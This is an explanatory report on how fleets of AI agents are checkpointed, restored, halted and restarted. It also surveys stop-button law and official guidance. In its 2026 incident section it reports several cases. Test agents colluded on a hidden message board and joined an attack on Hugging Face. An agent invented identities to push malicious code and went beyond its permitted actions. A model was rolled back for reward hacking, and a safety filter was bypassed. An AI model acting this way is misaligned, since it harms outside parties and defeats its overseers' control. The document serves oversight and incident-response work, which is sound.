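In three of four comparisons, DART and LangGraph's built-in restore both succeeded. In the fourth, a scheduling task where later work was already final, LangGraph's restore never succeeded. DART found a checkpoint from which it had to repeat only one action, while rerunning the whole task meant repeating about 25.

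DART responds only to failures that software can observe, such as a timeout or a missing input. It wouldn't detect outdated calendar data unless something else reported it. People also have to define in advance where each subtask ends and which of its outputs other subtasks use.

Rerunning the whole scheduling task would send a second set of invitations unless an effect log or an idempotency key prevented it. Yang and colleagues therefore seem to go too far in describing a full rerun as always safe.

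In the invoice job, suppose the checker approved invoice 16 using the old price list and the payer has already paid it. Rolling back only the checker would leave a payment without an approval. The coordinator should keep the payment on record, have the checker recheck the invoice, and ask the supplier for a refund if the price was too high.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. In most of the systems it covers, an operator who finds a false record after an irreversible action can't trace which decisions need repair.

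### Checking a restore in advance

Formal reasoning can rule out some unsafe restores. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for one purchase and authorises payment to a supplier. Then it restores the checkpoint to compare another supplier. The restored state contains neither the approval nor the payment, so the agent may request approval again or also pay the second supplier.

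Their method checks each restore, fork or merge before it takes effect, using a record that the agent can't change. The record must show

1. how the task is structured and which results it must still be able to reach,
2. which tool calls refer to the same action,
3. what the system has already authorised and how far each call has got, and
4. which rules apply to calls that overlap with the change.

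Leaving out any of these can lead to a wrong verdict. With the record, the system recognises the repeated approval request, reuses the first approval and blocks a second payment.

The check first lists every order of actions that completes the task without breaking the rules. It then deletes any order that could, partway through, make another required result impossible. Each deletion can make other orders unsafe, so the check repeats this step until there is nothing left to delete. If no orders remain, it rejects the restore, fork or merge.

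Suppose a software team wants to keep two kinds of release possible. In a normal release, somebody approves the software and then deploys it. In an emergency release, somebody deploys it first and then files a report. The rules forbid approval after deployment.

- The list begins with "approve, deploy" and "deploy, report".
- If deployment comes first, a normal release could be completed only by approving afterwards, which is forbidden. The check deletes "deploy, report".
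- The emergency release now has no way to finish, so the two results can't both stay possible even at the start. The check deletes "approve, deploy".

The list is empty, so the check rejects the combined plan, even though each kind of release is allowed on its own. The team would have to give up one kind, and whoever required that result would have to agree.

A verdict applies only to the record the check examined. If any tool call goes through before the restore takes effect, the system has to check again.

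Zheng and colleagues prove that the method accepts a change exactly when a safe way to continue exists, and they verified part of the theory by computer. But the method requires every tool call to pass through a trusted program, and the possible calls and their orders to form a finite list. An invoice job could meet these conditions, but a research agent that invents its next step probably couldn't. The check also covers only rules and past actions, so it could prevent a second payment for invoice 17 but wouldn't detect a change in the outside world, such as the supplier's new bank details.

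### Permissions after a restore

A saved permission can also be out of date. Suppose a manager approves one large payment, and the payer makes it. If the operator then restores the payer to a moment between the approval and the payment, the payer will hold an approval that looks unused.

In the ACRFence experiments, Zheng and colleagues tested reused approvals with two versions of a simulated approval service. One checked only that an approval was genuine, and accepted a used approval in both attempts. The other also kept a record of used approvals, and rejected every reuse. Two attempts are very few, but the result follows from how the services work. The service that accepts an approval can prevent reuse by recording its use somewhere that restoring the agent doesn't affect.

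The record must also survive a restore. The same paper cites a report that a single-use token in HashiCorp's Vault, a program that stores passwords and access keys, reappeared after someone restored the database from a snapshot.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that rechecks permissions whenever it forks an agent from a checkpoint. It compares the saved permissions with the original agent's current ones and removes any that have expired or been revoked. It also removes every permission with a limited number of uses. The fork's spending limit comes out of the current budget, and the system discards any actions the saved agent was about to take.

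A forked payer could therefore still read the supplier records if the original can, but it would need a new approval for the large payment. This sometimes means asking a manager twice, a minor inconvenience that prevents one approval from being used twice.

When the answer to an approval request arrives, the system also checks that the agent, the details of the request and the thing it affects are still the same. A manager's approval of a payment to the supplier's old account, for example, wouldn't cover a payment to the new one. A one-time permission also counts as used if the outcome of the action is unknown.

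Zhang tested his own system on 33 tasks and reports no unauthorised effects (0 of 119) and no wrongly refused actions (0 of 119).

### How agents handle changed instructions

Once the harness has found what changed, the agents have to act on it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models do this on 165 web tasks, such as finding a route on a map or shopping online. Each agent began with a request that was incomplete, partly wrong or too restrictive. The researchers recorded a run with only that request, replayed the first 60% of it, then added a message that supplied the missing detail, corrected the error or withdrew the restriction.

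The table shows how many tasks the agents completed as the user finally wanted. The first two columns of results are for an added detail, and the last is for three changes of mixed kinds:

| Model | Detail never given | Detail given at 60% | Three changes given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% | 21% |
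| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% | 24% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% | 14% |

Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the message. Depending on the model, the message turned a success into a failure in only one to five of the 165 tasks.

The low scores in the first column are expected because those agents never received information they needed. The improvement shows that the agents could use the message, but it doesn't measure how much harder a mid-task change is than a complete request at the start. Newer models have since replaced the strongest ones tested and may do better.

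An agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user gave a different starting point. In a failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. In a successful run, it changed the field and calculated the route again. The payer could make a similar mistake by acknowledging a supplier's new bank account and then submitting a payment form that still contains the old one.

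After a pause, as after these interruptions, an agent has to replace old assumptions while keeping the work that is still good. But the agents in the study kept their full conversations and open web pages, and a message gave them the information they needed. After a three-day pause, an agent may have been logged out, and facts may have changed without anyone noticing. Continuing after a pause is therefore probably harder, although a planned pause gives the operator time to look for changes and correct saved forms before any agent acts.

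### A restart sequence

These methods suggest an order for restarting a fleet, but that order is inferred from separate studies, none of which tested the whole sequence.

1. **Settle unknown outcomes.** A supervising program does this while every agent is still halted. Agent libOS refuses to continue a run automatically while an external action has an unknown outcome. In the invoice job, it should be enough to set aside the affected invoices and let the others go ahead.

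2. **Recheck the facts and choose the checkpoints.** The harness looks up everything that the agents will act on and that could have changed, such as bank details, amounts and instructions. If a fault caused the halt, the operator finds out when it entered the saved state, rules out later checkpoints and checks whether other agents have used the affected work.

3. **Recheck permissions.** The harness removes permissions that have expired or been used, and asks again for any approval whose details have changed. If the operator revoked the agents' logins during the halt, this is the time to issue new ones.

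4. **Tell each agent what happened.** The message should give the length of the pause, the facts that changed, any actions taken on the agent's behalf and the earlier conclusions that no longer hold. For the payer, it might say that three days have passed, that the supplier of invoice 17 has a new account, and that any form with the old account needs correcting. The harness should also check the account number in the payment request itself, in case the payer ignores the message.

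5. **Restart a few agents.** This step is an inference too, borrowed from the way companies release new software to a few users first. A mistake in the restart message or the restored files could affect every agent at once. The operator could start one checker, one payer and one mailer on a few small invoices, and compare each payment with the supplier records before it goes out.

6. **Restart the rest in groups.** The coordinator should hand out new invoices only after the agents have dealt with the old ones.

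A small first group reveals a fault that affects every agent, but it can easily miss a rarer one. If a fault affects a fraction *p* of the agents at random, the chance that at least one of the first *n* has it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 5% of agents have a fault, the chance that a restarted group includes at least one of them is 40% with ten agents and 92% with 50. In a fleet of 1,000, it makes sense to restart ten, then 50, then the rest, and to include every kind of agent in the first group. The operator also has to wait long enough after each restart for a fault to show. For an agent that makes payments, that means waiting at least until the first payments have arrived.

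If the same fault returns, restoring the same checkpoint again is unlikely to help. Zhang and Liu's software for the scripted tasks allowed at most three recovery attempts. A fleet that pays invoices should probably stop and wait for a person after the first failed restart, because each attempt can send real money.

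## What do law, official guidance and the halts of 2026 say about stopping and restarting?

So far, the invoice fleet's operator has decided when to halt and restart it. A government can also force a halt, as one did in June 2026. But most laws on the subject require only that somebody be able to stop an AI system. They don't specify what to save or when the work may continue.

### Three rules on stopping

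Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants. Suppliers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a halt "in a safe state". Under Article 26(5), an organisation that uses a high-risk system and has reason to think it presents a risk must suspend it. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the high-risk duties, so Article 14 will apply to some systems from 2 December 2027 and to others from 2 August 2028. Article 14 probably won't cover the invoice fleet, which doesn't seem to be high-risk.

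Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, examines the article in *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how law stops machines. Perez points out that the Act neither defines a safe state nor explains how to reach one. National authorities can order a dangerous system off the market, but the Act gives them no power over the stop button.

The main official text in the United States is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under its item MANAGE 2.4, mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate an AI system should be "in place and applied".

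Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require developers above a certain size to be able to stop running a model, cut off access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these four measures after a defined type of incident. The bill doesn't set a sequence for them. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its operating records.

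It had not become law by October 2026. A Senate bill announced in September also proposes an "emergency button", according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. The article raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT would be allowed to press the button for agents inside bought software.

### Six places to halt an agent

A single button is a poor fit for an agent because different companies run different parts of it. Perez identifies at least six sites where somebody can intervene:

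| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Tool calls the model has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | The organisation using the agent | A harness that may retry or find another route |
| The server running the harness | That organisation or its cloud provider | A harness that somebody can start again elsewhere |
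| The servers running the model | Model provider | A running harness, with tool calls already issued |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Processors already sold, since export controls cover buying them and not running them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Outside effects, and perhaps damaged logs |

No halt at any of these sites reverses a payment or recalls an e-mail.

If a fleet is going to resume, where it is stopped also determines how much anyone will know afterwards about what it did. If the provider stops the model while the payer is waiting for the bank, the harness can still record the bank's answer, but it can't if somebody cuts the power. But stopping the model is a bad choice if the harness would keep working through a long queue of tool calls.

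Perez found no law in force that covers the servers, processors or power supply, or that provides for stopping an agent at several sites at once. The Hugging Face incident revealed another site the laws don't cover, the shared software repository the agents used to message one another.

### Forty instruments, seven binding requirements

Perez surveyed 40 laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two South Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Of these, only the EU's act, the older Korean act and Vietnam's law apply to a system while it is running.

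The others stop a service or someone's use of it. Under the California act, for example, a provider has 96 hours to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. The system keeps running for every other customer.

Vietnam's law divides responsibility most completely. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also require a suspension, recall or reassessment. Korea's older act lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. Perez doubts this would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government with no organisation behind it.

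None of the seven fully covers how several parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when operation may resume. One of the Chinese measures comes closest on preservation, because it requires the provider of a human-like chat service to store the relevant records if it shuts the service down over a major security threat.

The companies' own policies have the same gap. OpenAI's policy commits it to halting development at a certain level of danger, and Google DeepMind's commits it to withholding a model from release, but neither provides for stopping a model already in use. Microsoft's 2022 standard is more practical because it requires developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, including how long each change takes to reach every endpoint.

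The figure of seven depends on what Perez counted. He left out measures that cut off a single user, and laws about older activities that now involve AI, such as driving. Texas, for example, can suspend the authorisation of a self-driving vehicle that isn't safe to operate. He used translations of the Chinese measures and says his list is probably incomplete. The survey therefore shows only that there is little AI-specific law on stopping, and general law can fill some of the gap.

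Perez also looked at how often anyone stops an AI system while it is doing harm. Two language models from different companies classified about 1,400 reported incidents using rules set in advance. He excluded those in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213. In about 80% of these, nobody stopped the system. Companies, regulators and courts made 209 of the 241 stops, and only 32 came from a technical mechanism built into the system.

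In 632 incidents, a stop would have been possible but for a lack of legal or institutional authority (506 incidents) or technology (126). Among highly autonomous systems, however, 30 of 35 lacked the technology. Of those 30, 23 were vehicles or robots and only six were software agents, so the figures are weak evidence about fleets.

The other figures also have limitations. The database contains only reported incidents, so it may miss stops that prevented harm. Perez classed the spread of deepfakes as a legal problem, which raises the share of cases that lacked authority. When he rechecked 24 difficult cases on which both models had agreed, he changed five.

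### Halts in 2026

The halt that affected the most people was based on export controls. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. It gave a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, to a small group of security specialists. On 12 June, after someone showed how to bypass the filters, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

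It then trained a new filter to block the demonstrated method and restored access in stages, ending with worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Perez thinks current law on stopping AI almost entirely neglects this kind of staged return, which requires evidence before reopening.

An order like this halts the model but not the customers' harnesses. If the invoice fleet had relied on Fable 5, its agents would have lost their model without warning while their scheduled jobs and background commands kept running. The harness should treat such a loss as a pause, save its state and stop retrying. By the time the model came back 19 days later, any idempotency key with a 24-hour limit would have expired. The new filter might also have blocked requests the model had previously answered, so the operator would have had to treat the resumed agents as changed.

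In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems, with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They reached the open internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

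Hugging Face had the evidence that the fleet needed stopping, but it could only shut the agents out of its own systems. Only OpenAI could halt them. The incident also shows why testing agents one at a time isn't enough. As Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues, a test of one agent can miss what a group can do together.

A smaller halt the same month went faster because one organisation had both the evidence of the problem and the controls to stop the agents. Agents in a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. One tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to get it approved, but a human maintainer refused. According to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, the institute noticed unusual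 data transfers on 28 July, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

OpenAI's pause in August was only partial. On 7 August, it announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. Development continued, but OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, and moved the model into isolated test environments with limited access to networks and tools. In effect, a paused activity could restart once it met the new controls, so different activities could resume at different times.

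Developers also sometimes return a model to an earlier state. In August, Anthropic disclosed that in February it had rolled back the training of another model, Mythos Preview, after finding reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers intended. A model's newest saved version, like an agent's newest checkpoint, can be unfit to continue from.

### Guidance on halting and restarting

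Official guidance has developed faster than law, and it deals more fully with the parts of a system that remain active after a stop. In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published advice warning that stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough, according to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*. Operators may also have to restrict network access and break the links between agents and the machines that run their models, which in Perez's terms means intervening at several sites.

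Participants at a NIST workshop in May reached a similar view, noting that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to many services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. NIST plans to revise its general guide to computer incidents, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that a new part may cover AI systems that malfunction or cause harm without an attack.

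The most detailed advice on restarting came on 16 October 2026, when NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The document uses the term "SI control incident" for an event in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which is what the US government now calls AI.

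Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describe the recommended steps, which fit together roughly as follows:

1. Cut off the agent automatically and, if the incident is serious, suspend the training or testing of similar agents.
2. Preserve the model's weights, the checkpoints saved during training, and logs that nobody can alter.
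3. Disable every password and access key the agent may have used.
4. Rebuild the affected environments from verified copies, and search for anything the agent left behind to get back in.
5. Before restarting, check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work.
6. Resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk.

After a planned pause, the operator restores the workspace and continues. After an incident like this, the old workspace is evidence and may contain a trap, so the operator keeps a copy for the investigators and builds a new workspace. The effect log still has to carry over from the old one, because the restart checks in step 5 concern containment, and a fleet could pass all of them and still pay invoice 17 twice.

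The definition of a control incident also has a gap that matters for fleets, because it excludes actions that an attacker directed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that such actions count as instructed, for example when the attacker hid text in a document. If a forged letter persuaded the payer to send money, that would not be a control incident, although the operator would need to respond in much the same way.

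In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the practices overlook the victims. He counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach. His company sells security services, but the delay supports his advice that affected organisations should keep their own records out of the agents' reach, because they can't depend on the fleet's operator to report an incident in time.

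International agreement is at an earlier stage. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the second Singapore Consensus in July, a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on agents lists interruptibility as the eighth of its ten principles. It warns that the evidence behind the principles varies, and that practices for systems of several agents are still being researched.

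### The stand-down drill

Several writers want operators to practise a halt before they need one. Homeland Security News Wire describes a stand-down drill in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped acting and can no longer reach any system. The organisation should run the drill with the agents working as a team, and give them no access to real systems until they pass.

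In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky suggests a concrete test for network operators. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a message waiting to go to a supplier and an account update waiting in a queue. Halfway through, the operator withdraws the agent's permission. Somebody then checks independently, without accepting a green light on a dashboard as evidence, that the waiting actions stopped, the login no longer works, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all.

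The drill should also test who can give the order to stop. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. The harness should verify who sent the order, because a fleet that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage.

Drills may help people as well as software. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. One case doesn't prove that the campaign worked, but an operator who has never halted a fleet might also hesitate.

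If a fleet has to resume after a halt, the drill should include the restart. The company could connect the invoice fleet to a simulated bank, schedule one payment for later, have the checker start a sub-agent on another machine, and order the halt while a payment request is still unanswered. The halt passes if the simulated bank receives no new request while the fleet is stopped. The company would then resume the fleet, let it finish, and check that the simulated bank received exactly one payment for each approved invoice.
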